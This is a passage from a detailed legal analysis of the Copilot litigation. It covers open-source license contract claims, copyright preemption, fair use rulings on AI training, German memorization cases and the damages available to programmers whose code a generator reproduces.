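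OpenAI and Microsoft may try to rely on the same terms, which define "GitHub" to include its affiliates, contractors and licensors. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has a good argument that it is covered. OpenAI would have to show that it was acting for GitHub when it used the code. The definition gives neither company more rights than GitHub has.

None of this binds an author whose code someone else uploaded. Open-source licenses let people copy projects to GitHub, and many projects have copies there that their authors didn't upload. The person who uploads a copy can't give GitHub more rights than the original license allows.

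The second contract claim comes from a sentence in the same document: the license to GitHub "does not grant GitHub the right to sell Your Content". This claim avoids the problem of acceptance, because GitHub wrote the terms and the programmers agreed to them when they opened their accounts, but it has two other weaknesses.

The programmers must show that GitHub sells their code. GitHub charges for access to a tool that usually writes new text, and only a small share of its suggestions closely match existing code. If Copilot returned version (a) to a paying customer, the author could fairly say that the customer paid for the function. It would be much harder to describe the entire subscription as a sale of code from every public repository.

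The sentence also limits the permission GitHub receives, much like a condition, and contains no promise never to sell the code. Selling the code without permission would therefore look more like copyright infringement than breach of contract. GitHub could add that it may have separate permission under the MIT License, which expressly allows anyone to sell copies that carry the notice. It would then need to comply with that license, so the dispute would again be about attribution.

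### Whether federal copyright law displaces the claim

Even if there was a contract and the companies broke it, federal law may prevent the programmers from enforcing it. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state claim if the claim both concerns material that copyright covers and enforces a right equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Code meets the first requirement. To decide the second, courts usually ask whether the claim contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement.

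The programmers can argue that they are enforcing a promise to give credit, and that this claim isn't equivalent to anything in the Copyright Act because copyright gives programmers no general right to credit. The companies can reply that the programmers are really complaining that the companies reproduced and distributed code without permission, which copyright law covers.

Tigar's view that the attribution terms are probably conditions makes the companies' description more convincing. If attribution is a condition, a user who omits the notice has no permission and the wrong is unlicensed copying, whereas breaking a separate promise to attribute would be a different wrong. Reading the terms as conditions would therefore best support an infringement claim but most endanger the contract claim. Tigar did not discuss preemption of the contract claim in his June 2024 order, and the defendants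 can still raise it.

Courts have decided five similar disputes in different ways.

| Case | What the defendant had allegedly agreed to | Did copyright law displace the contract claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, after the appeal (2009) | To keep the notices on open-source files | Yes |
| *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) | To release source code under the GPL | No |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | Not to copy song lyrics from a website for commercial use | Yes |
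| *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* (2022 and 2023) | To give TV owners source code under the GPL | No |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | Not to collect posts from a social network automatically | Yes, on a different ground |

The later history of *Jacobsen* is the most unfavorable to the programmers. After the Federal Circuit sent the case back, the trial judge dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim as preempted because it rested on the same copying and distribution as his infringement claim. The notices resembled those in *Doe*, and the judge sat in the same district as Tigar. But Jacobsen could still seek a remedy through his infringement claim, and one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

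*ML Genius* is better known but less similar. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions. It claimed breach of its terms of service because it did not own the copyright in the songs. The Second Circuit held that a promise not to copy the lyrics was equivalent to copyright, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to take the case. The programmers in *Doe* own their code and object to copying without credit, not to copying itself. Their licenses allow anyone to copy, so they are hard to call a private ban on copying. Still, the companies could answer that a license to copy only with credit forbids all other copying, which copyright already covers.

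In *X Corp.*, the owner of the social network X sued Bright Data, which collects and sells public web data. Judge William Alsup found that X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, because they would have let X control posts that its users owned and block copying that fair use might permit. He did not rely on Section 301 for this part of his ruling. The programmers are not claiming other people's work, but the concern about fair use could still affect a contract claim aimed at training, since a court may be reluctant to let an unsigned license take away a freedom that Congress provided. Version 3.0 of the GPL acknowledges users' fair use rights.

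On the other side, the judge in *Artifex* held that the duty to release source code went beyond anything in the Copyright Act. The Ninth Circuit has also been fairly receptive to contract claims. In *MDY* it let a related state claim by Blizzard go forward, reasoning that contractual rights are usually not equivalent to copyright. That principle fits Blizzard's ban on automated play better than a notice requirement, because automated play involves no unlicensed copying. A duty to print a name on each copy falls somewhere between Blizzard's ban and a simple ban on copying.

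The contract claim seems somewhat more likely than not to survive preemption in the Ninth Circuit, because the license requires users to include the original programmer's name, which copyright law alone would never require. The plaintiffs would improve their chances by asking for the missing notices rather than for payment for the copying.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

The fullest test of a contract claim under an open-source license is taking place in a California state court. The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software licensed under GPL 2.0 and a related license. It sued Vizio in 2021 for the source code that these licenses entitle recipients to receive. It seeks only an order requiring Vizio to comply with the licenses, not money.

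Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright license, not a contract. Judge Josephine Staton rejected that argument on May 13, 2022, and sent the case back to state court, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports. The state court was free to decide preemption for itself, and on December 29, 2023, it also held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim. It denied Vizio's motion for summary judgment, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

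These rulings help the programmers because the GPL requires anyone who distributes covered software to supply both source code and notices. If the duty to supply source code is more than a restriction on copying, the duty to supply an author's name could be too. But the analogy is limited because the Conservancy wants source code that Vizio can still supply. A programmer who seeks damages for a missing notice is complaining about copies that already exist, which is closer to an ordinary infringement claim.

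Unlike the programmers in *Doe*, who are the licensors, the Conservancy did not write the software, so it also has to show that the license gives enforceable rights to people who merely receive a copy. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) describes this as the group's right as a "third-party beneficiary", someone whom a contract between two others is meant to benefit. If the Conservancy wins, a Copilot customer who receives GPL code might be able to demand the license terms or the source without waiting for the author to sue.

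On December 4, 2025, Sandy Leal, the judge in the state case, issued a tentative ruling that Vizio had a duty to provide the source code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). A tentative ruling only tells the lawyers which way a judge is leaning before a hearing. On December 23 she decided for Vizio on a narrower point, ruling that GPL 2.0 does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on the device. The Software Freedom Conservancy says it never claimed the license required a device to keep working after such changes, and considers the ruling irrelevant to its case.

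In February 2026, Leal held that the main dispute had to go to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that she found the rights of recipients unsettled, partly because the two sides dispute what the license was intended to do. The jury would also have to consider a separate argument that Vizio made its own promise. The televisions had a menu that offered source code on request, and the Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. Vizio disputes when this happened and who made the request.

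The trial was scheduled for January 2026 but was postponed because an older case needed the courtroom. PPC Land reported a new date of August 10, 2026. There appear to be no public reports of whether the trial took place or how it ended. A jury's verdict would not bind Tigar, but a reasoned decision by a California appeals court on what the GPL promises would carry real weight, because federal courts follow state courts on questions of state contract law.

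### The claim applied to the example function

Version (a), the verbatim copy, gives the author a good argument that the attribution terms apply. The MIT License requires attribution only if the forty lines are a "substantial portion" of the original software, and courts haven't settled whether to measure this by length or by importance. A function that the rest of the project depends on could be substantial even if it is short.

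The author can show a breach by proving that the company supplied a copy without the notice, and does not have to explain what happened to the two comment lines. But the author must still prove that the company accepted the license, and that neither GitHub's terms nor preemption defeats the claim.

The contract claim makes the biggest difference for version (b), because the licenses contain no identicality requirement. The GPL expressly covers modified versions, and a portion of a program copied with new variable names is still a portion of it. The best examples in the five programmers' complaint are of this kind. The author must still prove that the code came from the original file.

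Version (c) breaks no license if it is independent code for the same task. A contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, can protect an idea that copyright doesn't, but these licenses don't do so. The MIT License covers the software and portions of it, and GPL 2.0 defines a work based on the program by reference to copyright law. Even if a model learned how to parse dates from the author's file, these terms would require no notice unless its output also reproduced the way the author had written the code.

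## Copyright infringement: the claim the plaintiffs did not bring

A generator that returns the example function verbatim copies the author's code and delivers it to a customer. Only the copyright owner may do either, unless a license or a defense applies. An infringement claim doesn't depend on who deleted the notice or whether GitHub ever agreed to the MIT License. The missing notice matters because attribution is probably a condition of the license, in which case a copy without the notice falls outside it.

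The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't affect claims for copyright infringement. Even CCIA, which supported the defendants, accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability. But the programmers have left infringement out of every version of their complaint.

### Why the programmers may have left it out

One likely reason the programmers did not sue for infringement is that they hoped to keep fair use out of the case. They wrote in their complaint that fair use is a defense only to copyright infringement, not to their DMCA and contract claims. GitHub was already relying on fair use to defend its training, and in 2022 no American court had decided whether that defense applied. The plan was reasonable at the time, but in *Kadrey* a finding of fair use later defeated a DMCA claim too.

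The programmers don't appear to have explained the omission further. Registration requirements and the difficulty of bringing a class action probably mattered as well, but this is an inference from how copyright law works.

The owner of an American work can't sue for infringement until the US Copyright Office has registered the work. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a pending application is not enough. Contract claims don't require registration, and most courts don't require it for Section 1202(b) claims either. Few open-source programmers register their code. The code may change every day, and a registration covers only the version they submit.

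The five plaintiffs could have registered their own copyrights within a few months. Registration is a bigger problem for the class they want to represent because the class is so large. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, the court certified a class but limited it to books registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. A similar rule would probably exclude most programmers on GitHub.

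A class action for damages also requires that the questions the members share outweigh the individual ones. If the claim concerns output, each programmer has to show which code is theirs, that copyright protects it, and that Copilot returned it. A claim about training is easier to bring as a class action because the model's developer copies millions of repositories in the same way. But then fair use becomes the main dispute, and if the programmers lose on it, the whole class loses.

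Fair use is the most convincing explanation for why the plaintiffs did not claim copyright infringement, followed by registration. The need for individual proof is a weaker explanation than it seems, because a class suing over output under the DMCA or a license has much the same problem.

Leaving out an infringement claim has weakened the programmers' case considerably. With one, they could be sure of staying in federal court and could readily answer the argument that breaking a license condition is a matter for copyright law. They could ask Tigar for permission to add the claim, but they would have to register their code and justify a four-year delay. Much of the early copying is probably too old to sue over, though every new copy that Copilot makes starts its own three-year limitations period.

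### Ownership, copying and similarity

To prove infringement, an author must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression from the work.

Contributors to an open-source project normally keep the copyright in what they write, unless they wrote it for an employer or signed it over to the project. So if four people have edited the example function, the person named in the header may own only some of the forty lines. The project's version history usually records who added each line, which is better evidence of authorship than most authors have.

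The author then has to show that the code came from the original. Courts usually infer copying from access and similarity because direct evidence is rare. Access is easy to show for Copilot. According to the complaint, as Miller quotes it, the tool was trained on "all available public GitHub repositories". For other models the author may first need the developer's records.

Similarity helps to prove copying when the task itself does not explain the similarity. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a suit over an AI legal search engine, ROSS had trained its system on questions that its contractors wrote from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. The questions looked more like the headnotes than like the opinions, and the judge considered this strong circumstantial evidence of copying, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use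 of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. Similarly, if the generated date parser repeats a misspelled error message from the author's file, the misspelling almost certainly came from that file, because parsing dates does not require it.

Showing that the model did not look anything up is no defense to copyright infringement. In a 1976 case over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord," a court found that Harrison had infringed an older song by copying it subconsciously. Memorization by a model is reasonably analogous, since the model reproduces the text without anyone deciding to copy it.

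Finally, the protected parts of the two works must be substantially similar. In the Ninth Circuit, a court first compares them objectively, often with the help of experts, and a jury then judges how similar they would seem to an ordinary audience. In *ROSS*, the judge needed no expert because, as a lawyer, he was an ordinary user of headnotes, but few judges are ordinary users of Python.

### What copyright protects in code

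Most courts compare programs using a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1992. The court breaks the plaintiff's program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. It then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect and compares what is left with the defendant's program. The Ninth Circuit uses a similar analysis.

The filter removes several kinds of material:

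- methods and functions, such as turning any date into one format;
- code that efficiency dictates, or that a programmer could write in only a few ways (lawyers call this "merger," because the idea and its expression can't be separated);
- standard elements that hardware, compatibility or ordinary programming practice requires;
- material from the public domain or from other authors.

The example function would lose many of its forty lines. There are few sensible ways to check that a month lies between 1 and 12, or to call Python's standard date library. Even the order in which the function tries date formats may be functional, because 03/04/2026 means March in one country and April in another. That might leave the way the author divides the job into steps, the comments and error messages, and perhaps an unusual treatment of two-digit years.

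Short code can still qualify. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed by copying `rangeCheck`, a nine-line function that checks whether a range fits inside a list. Google argued that nine lines among millions were too trivial to count, and the trial judge, William Alsup, who programs as a hobby, had remarked that he had written such code many times. The Federal Circuit still affirmed the verdict in 2014. Google had admitted copying the function, so the case is better evidence that copying a small amount can infringe than that every small function deserves protection.

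The Third Circuit took a fairly generous view of short texts when it decided the *ROSS* appeal on September 29, 2026. According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Westlaw's editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language. She still found the headnotes creative enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since there are only so many accurate ways to summarize a point of law. Programmers face even tighter limits because their code also has to run, so the ruling helps them only a little.

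When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, the Ninth Circuit gives the work "thin" protection, so only a virtually identical copy infringes. A date parser could well receive only thin protection.

### The three versions of the function

Infringement is easiest to prove for version (a). It contains every protected element of the original, so even thin protection is enough. The author loses only if the filter removes practically everything, which is more likely for a ten-line function than for a forty-line one.

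Version (b) should usually infringe too. A court can match it to the original line by line, and the steps, error messages and odd choices remain. New names remove some of the author's expression, but a copier can't escape infringement by changing a few words. If copyright protection is thin, the provider could argue that the two texts are no longer virtually identical. That argument would be weak if only the names differ and stronger if the model has also rearranged the statements.

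Version (c) probably doesn't infringe, and *Altai* shows why. An Altai employee had copied about 30 percent of an Altai program from Computer Associates' code. When Altai found out, it had programmers who had not seen the copied code rewrite those parts. The original program infringed, but the rewritten one did not. Unlike those programmers, the model was trained on the code at issue, the author's file, which makes copying easier to infer. But the author would still have to identify protected expression in the new code, and it isn't enough that the code does the same job in a different way.

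### The user or the provider

A user who accepts version (a) and ships it in a product has copied and distributed the function, and Copilot's failure to name an author is no defense. Suing users is seldom attractive, though. They are hard to find if their source code is secret, and many would add the notice when asked. Microsoft also promised in 2023 to defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims if they use its filters.

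The provider may be directly liable for making and sending the copy. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that runs an automated system is a direct infringer only if its own conduct caused the copying. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a suit over photographs on a real-estate site, the court asked whether Zillow had selected the material, started the copying, or exercised control beyond the general operation of its site.

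On balance, the provider seems a more natural direct infringer than the user when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular work. GitHub can compare itself to the owner of a photocopier, since Copilot produces no code until a user types a prompt. But a person at a photocopier chooses what to copy, while Copilot's user asked for a date parser and had probably never heard of the author. GitHub and OpenAI chose the training data and designed the system that produced the forty lines. The comparison also fits awkwardly with the Ninth Circuit's description of Copilot, because if the tools "create new works", as Miller wrote, it is hard to say that the user created them. The answer could be different if the user pastes in half of the author's file and asks for the rest.

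An author who can't establish direct liability might try to hold the provider responsible for infringement by its users. The Supreme Court made that much harder on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after receiving thousands of notices that they were sharing music illegally. The Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

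Copilot fits neither description. GitHub doesn't advertise it as a way to copy other people's code, and Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a service counts as tailored to infringement only if it isn't capable of substantial lawful uses. Most of Copilot's suggestions match no public code. Knowledge of infringement isn't enough for a contributory claim, so an author gains little by sending GitHub proof that Copilot keeps returning the example function.

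Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in *Cox* but worried that such a narrow rule would leave copyright owners with little recourse against intermediaries, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. That concern applies less to code generators, because Cox only carried files its customers had chosen, while a generator supplies the text itself. The decision doesn't protect a company that makes the infringing copy.

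A company can also be vicariously liable if it can stop the infringement and profits directly from it. *Cox* didn't change that rule, because a lower court had already rejected the vicarious claim. GitHub's duplicate filter shows that it has some control over what Copilot returns. But the author would have to connect GitHub's profit to the infringement, and customers pay for Copilot because it writes code quickly, not because a few suggestions are copies.

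### Fair use and training

The claim over training is simple until the defendant raises fair use. A developer that downloads the author's file and puts it into a training set has copied the whole work, whatever the model later returns. Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling* lists the four factors that determine fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's value or market. Courts give the first and last the most weight. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

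Three rulings now provide most of the guidance, though none of them concerns code.

| Case | What the company copied | What it built | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 23, 2025) | Books, some purchased and some pirated | Claude, a general language model | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 25, 2025) | Books from pirate sites | Llama, a general language model | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors had offered |
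| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (September 29, 2026) | Westlaw headnotes | A legal search engine that competed with Westlaw | Not fair use |

In *Bartz*, Alsup called the training highly transformative. The plaintiffs complained that Claude would produce competing books, and he replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. He treated the pirated library separately because Anthropic had kept pirated copies of books it could have bought. Public code doesn't raise that issue, since anyone may download it from GitHub for free. Under *Bartz*, training on open-source code is therefore about as safe as training can be. But the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had software in place to prevent this. An author who had version (a) would therefore be bringing a claim that *Bartz* did not decide.

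In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria reached the same result two days later but disagreed with much of this reasoning. He thought a model could do serious harm by flooding the market with competing works, even if none was a copy, and that training without permission would often be unlawful for that reason. Meta won because the authors had almost no evidence of such harm. Llama could not be made to produce more than about fifty words from any of their books. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors later asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already disagreed on the question.

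Programmers could make a stronger case than those authors on copying, because Ding and colleagues have since found models that reproduce most of a public GitHub project, but they would probably have a weaker one on market harm. The programmer who wrote the example function has no sales to lose. A programmer could point to fewer users, sponsors or consulting jobs, but would need figures and would have to persuade a court that such losses count. Programmers who sell the same code under a commercial license, as Artifex does with Ghostscript, have a real market and a much better claim.

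*ROSS* is the only one of these rulings from an appeals court and the only one against the developer. ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only to train its system and never showed them to anyone. The Third Circuit was willing to treat that as a slight difference, but it looked at the purpose of the training, which was to build a product that, like Westlaw's headnotes, helped people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a business consultant's commentary, quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

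The Third Circuit had to address earlier software cases that favored copying. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), for instance, the Supreme Court held that Google could copy about 11,500 lines of Java so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. The Third Circuit read such cases as allowing copying that is necessary to access functional material or make programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because they saved time, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

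*ROSS* can support either side in a dispute over code. Copilot arguably serves the same purpose as the author's function, since both provide software. A programmer who needs a date parser can now ask Copilot for one instead of installing the author's package. But a general code generator isn't designed to replace one library, and it can't learn to program without training on a great deal of code. The court also stressed that ROSS's system was not generative and returned only passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect other courts to test how far the reasoning goes. The reasoning fits best where a company trains a specialized tool on a rival's commercial library and sells it to the same customers. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are closer comparisons for a small function that its author gives away.

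Another Third Circuit ruling shows why a lack of sales matters. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, decided in April 2026, a website had republished, word for word, technical standards that governments had made part of their building codes. The court held that the copying was probably fair, partly because the site served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* adds that the decision depended on ASTM's failure to prove that the site had taken over its market. A programmer who charges nothing could easily fail to prove this too.

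The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind courts in California. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the court refused to rehear the case, and that ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear it. If the justices take the case, they could decide for the first time when training an AI system is fair use.

Even if training on the example function was fair use, the provider may still infringe by delivering version (a) to customers, so output needs a separate analysis. The copy includes the whole original and does the same job for the same kind of user. The provider's best arguments are that code is functional, which weakens its protection, and that the author lost no money. Those arguments might be enough for a short fragment, but they are weak for a complete function in a paid product.

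### Whether breaking the license affects fair use

Breach of the MIT License matters to an infringement claim only if the fair use defense fails. If training on the author's file is fair use, the developer doesn't need the license under copyright law, and leaving out the notice doesn't make the training an infringement. Otherwise, the developer needs the license and has to keep the notice.

It could still affect the four factors somewhat. Courts have sometimes considered whether the defendant acted in good faith, although the Supreme Court expressed doubts about this in *Google v. Oracle*. In *ROSS*, the company had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this violated Westlaw's terms, and an employee had posed as a lawyer in solo practice. According to Brinsa, the court counted this conduct against ROSS in a footnote, to whatever extent good faith still matters.

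Downloading a public repository involves no deception, so the footnote doesn't help programmers much. It would be more useful against a company that deliberately deleted license headers to make its sources harder to recognize. Even then, the court would probably give the deletion little weight compared with purpose and market harm.

An author could also cite *Jacobsen* to argue that free code is offered in exchange for credit, and that a generator that drops the notice takes the code without giving anything in return. This is the best market argument available to free-software authors. It works better against output than against training, because a customer who receives the function without a name might otherwise have found the project, while a copy on a company's server doesn't deprive the author of readers. No court appears to have accepted the argument in a fair use case about AI, and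 a judge could object that the fourth factor protects the market for a work, not its author's reputation.

### A different answer in Germany

German courts have been more willing to treat memorization itself as copying. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in its favor on November 11, 2025. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics because simple prompts could reproduce them, and that the output was a further infringement. It held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for that output.

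European law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access, including computer programs, to analyze them, unless the owner has reserved the right. In the Munich court's view, the exception can permit the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not a lasting copy in the finished model. A German author would therefore have trouble objecting to training on public code as such, but would have a much better claim if the model had memorized the example function.

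The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's suit against the American AI music company Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorization to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song in compressed form. The court found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model and the output. It also applied American fair use law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's defense, noting that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

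Programmers could use the Munich court's reasoning about memorization, but some of its other reasoning wouldn't help them. Public code has no download restrictions to get around, and the court could judge training in the United States because of a German rule for collecting societies, which an individual programmer can't invoke. Both rulings come from a court of first instance, and the Munich Higher Regional Court doesn't appear to have published a decision on an appeal in either case. Courts in other countries may also disagree. *The Freelance* notes that the Munich court's view of memorization contradicts a British ruling in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI.

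Section 13 of the German Copyright Act also gives authors a moral right that American programmers lack, the right to be recognized as the author of a work and to decide whether it carries a name. The right applies to software and to foreign authors, and it requires no registration. If a generator delivered version (a) in Germany without credit, the author could complain about the missing name without showing that anyone had removed it. Version (b) should lead to the same result if it keeps enough of the author's expression. Version (c) would not, because the author of one date parser has no right to credit for a different one.

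*GEMA v. OpenAI* did not test this right. The court rejected GEMA's complaint that the model had falsely attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but that is a different injury from omitting an author's name from a faithful copy. The right also does not cover code everywhere in Europe, since Britain excludes computer programs from its version.

A German author still has to prove which lines are theirs. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg for violating the GPL, and lost in 2016 because he had not shown clearly enough which parts of its product came from his code.

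## What an author could recover under each claim

An author who proves that a company gave customers the example function without its notice could recover millions of dollars or one dollar, depending on the claim. The DMCA sets a range of damages for each violation, and copyright law sets a range for each work. Contract law sets no range and compensates only for losses the author can prove.

### Damages per violation and per work

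Courts can award statutory damages, which fall within a fixed range and require no proof of loss. They suit open-source authors, who rarely lose sales when someone copies their code.

Statutory damages for each violation of Section 1202 range from $2,500 to $25,000. An author who wins can instead ask for actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the violation. Liability already requires knowledge, so there is no higher range for willful conduct, though a court can award more within the range. The court can triple the award if the defendant commits another violation within three years of a judgment, and can reduce or cancel it if the defendant proves that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

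Statutory damages for copyright infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work, however many copies the defendant made. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, which in the Ninth Circuit includes reckless disregard of the author's rights. A court would be more likely to find willfulness if a company kept returning the example function after its author complained. The minimum falls to $200 for an innocent infringer. A defendant generally can't claim innocence if it had access to a published copy with a proper copyright notice, so the claim would be hard for a company that trained on the author's file and easier for a customer who received only the forty lines.

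Authors can get statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. Authors who register later can still sue for actual losses and the infringer's profits. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that infringements after registration count as part of a series that began before it if they are of the same kind. An author who has lost these remedies therefore can't regain them for later copies by registering a function after discovering that a generator is reproducing it.

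DMCA damages do not depend on when the author registered the copyright. Bersh argues that Section 1202 permits disproportionate damages and that courts apply its intent requirement too weakly to limit them. Bersh is right to be concerned about the size of the damages, but the criticism of courts does not describe the Ninth Circuit well, because *Stevens v. CoreLogic* made the intent requirement difficult to meet there.

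### The $9 billion estimate

The programmers' lawyers estimated in November 2022 that DMCA damages alone would exceed $9 billion. A footnote in *Class Action Complaint* (Saveri, Williams, Zirpoli and colleagues, 2022), which they filed in the second of the two original cases, gives the calculation:

1,200,000 users × 1 unlawful output each × 3 violations per output × $2,500 = $9,000,000,000

The multiplication is correct and uses the lowest damages the statute allows. Microsoft reported the number of users in June 2022, but the other two inputs are much less certain.

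The plaintiffs' lawyers assumed that every user had received one unlawful output. Elsewhere in the complaint, they assumed that only 1 percent of users had, which gives 36,000 violations and damages of $90 million to $900 million. They took the 1 percent from GitHub's statement about how many *suggestions* may contain a match of more than about 150 characters, and applied it to *users*, who each receive many suggestions.

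GitHub's 2021 study found about one recited passage per ten weeks of use, which gives some support to the higher assumption. But the study did not establish who wrote the passages or what license covered them, and the class would have to connect each output to one of its members.

The lawyers also counted three violations per output, one each for the missing attribution, copyright notice and license terms. By that method, each output that omitted the two comment lines above the example function would count as three violations. The statute refers only to "each violation", and deleting a header in one keystroke is more naturally counted as one violation than three. Counting each output once reduces the estimate to $3 billion.

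Some courts might count even fewer violations. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania treated a news agency's distribution of a photograph to its subscribers as a single violation. GitHub could argue that releasing Copilot was also a single act. The comparison is imperfect because the agency sent everyone the same picture, while Copilot generates a separate response to each prompt.

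The Constitution may also limit the total of many small awards. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company made about 1.85 million unlawful calls, and the minimum of $500 per call came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether that total was disproportionate enough to violate due process, even though $500 for one call was lawful. A $9 billion award would face the same objection.

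CCIA argued that potential liability for every similar output would greatly suppress the development and use of AI. The Ninth Circuit's ruling removed that risk from this case because the remaining contract claims do not allow statutory damages.

### What a breach of contract is worth

In their last complaint, the *Second Amended Complaint* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2024), the programmers still asked for damages and an injunction. The US District Court for the Northern District of California struck two of their requests for money in June 2024.

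The programmers' claim for unjust enrichment would have made GitHub hand over what it gained from the breach. Tigar held that California law generally doesn't allow this when a valid contract defines the parties' rights. There are exceptions, such as when the contract is void or was obtained by fraud, but the programmers didn't allege any.

The programmers relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, which would let a plaintiff recover the profits from a deliberate breach if ordinary damages gave inadequate protection. That rule fits their situation well, but Tigar knew of no California authority that had adopted it. He also found a Ninth Circuit decision that helped the programmers but that they had not cited, *Foster Poultry Farms v. SunTrust Bank* (2010). He declined to follow it because it was not binding and relied on a California case in which the contract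 itself allowed such a remedy.

The ruling is a sound account of California law, but it means the programmers can't recover GitHub's profits if there is a valid contract. If there isn't one, they still can't recover those profits through unjust enrichment, because Tigar had already dismissed that claim as preempted. An infringement claim would have let them seek the profits.

The programmers also requested punitive damages, but they did not answer GitHub's objection, and Tigar treated that as abandoning the request. He added that California generally does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract.

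The remaining remedy is compensation for actual loss. If the programmers prove a breach but no measurable loss, California's Civil Code provides for nominal damages, a token sum that is often one dollar. They may not recover even that, because some courts have dismissed contract claims when the plaintiff suffered no actual damage.

### Measuring a loss when the code is free

An author's loss is easiest to measure when the author also sells the code. In *Artifex v. Hancom*, the judge allowed Artifex to use the price of its commercial license as a basis for damages. An author who charges companies for permission to omit the notice would have an even better measure, because that fee is the price of attribution.

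Most authors have never sold such a license, and courts are wary of inventing a price. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected a $1.3 billion award based on a hypothetical license because the evidence for its price was too speculative. The author of a free date parser would have even less evidence than Oracle, which at least had a business selling software.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* shows how uncertain the value of free code can be. In January 2009, after the appeal, the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction on the copyright claim because Jacobsen had offered no evidence of actual harm. Later that year, the judge let him pursue money damages because there was evidence of the value of the volunteers' work. Katzer settled in 2010, agreeing to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction.

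The cost of writing the code is a poor measure of the harm from missing attribution, though it is a convenient figure. If the author spent two days on the example function, that time was spent whether or not Copilot's output names the author, and the author still has the code.

Loss of reputation is closer to the real injury, and *Jacobsen* supports treating it as an economic one, but it is hard to show how much the author lost. A fall in downloads might have many causes, and someone who accepts a date parser from Copilot may never have looked for the project otherwise.

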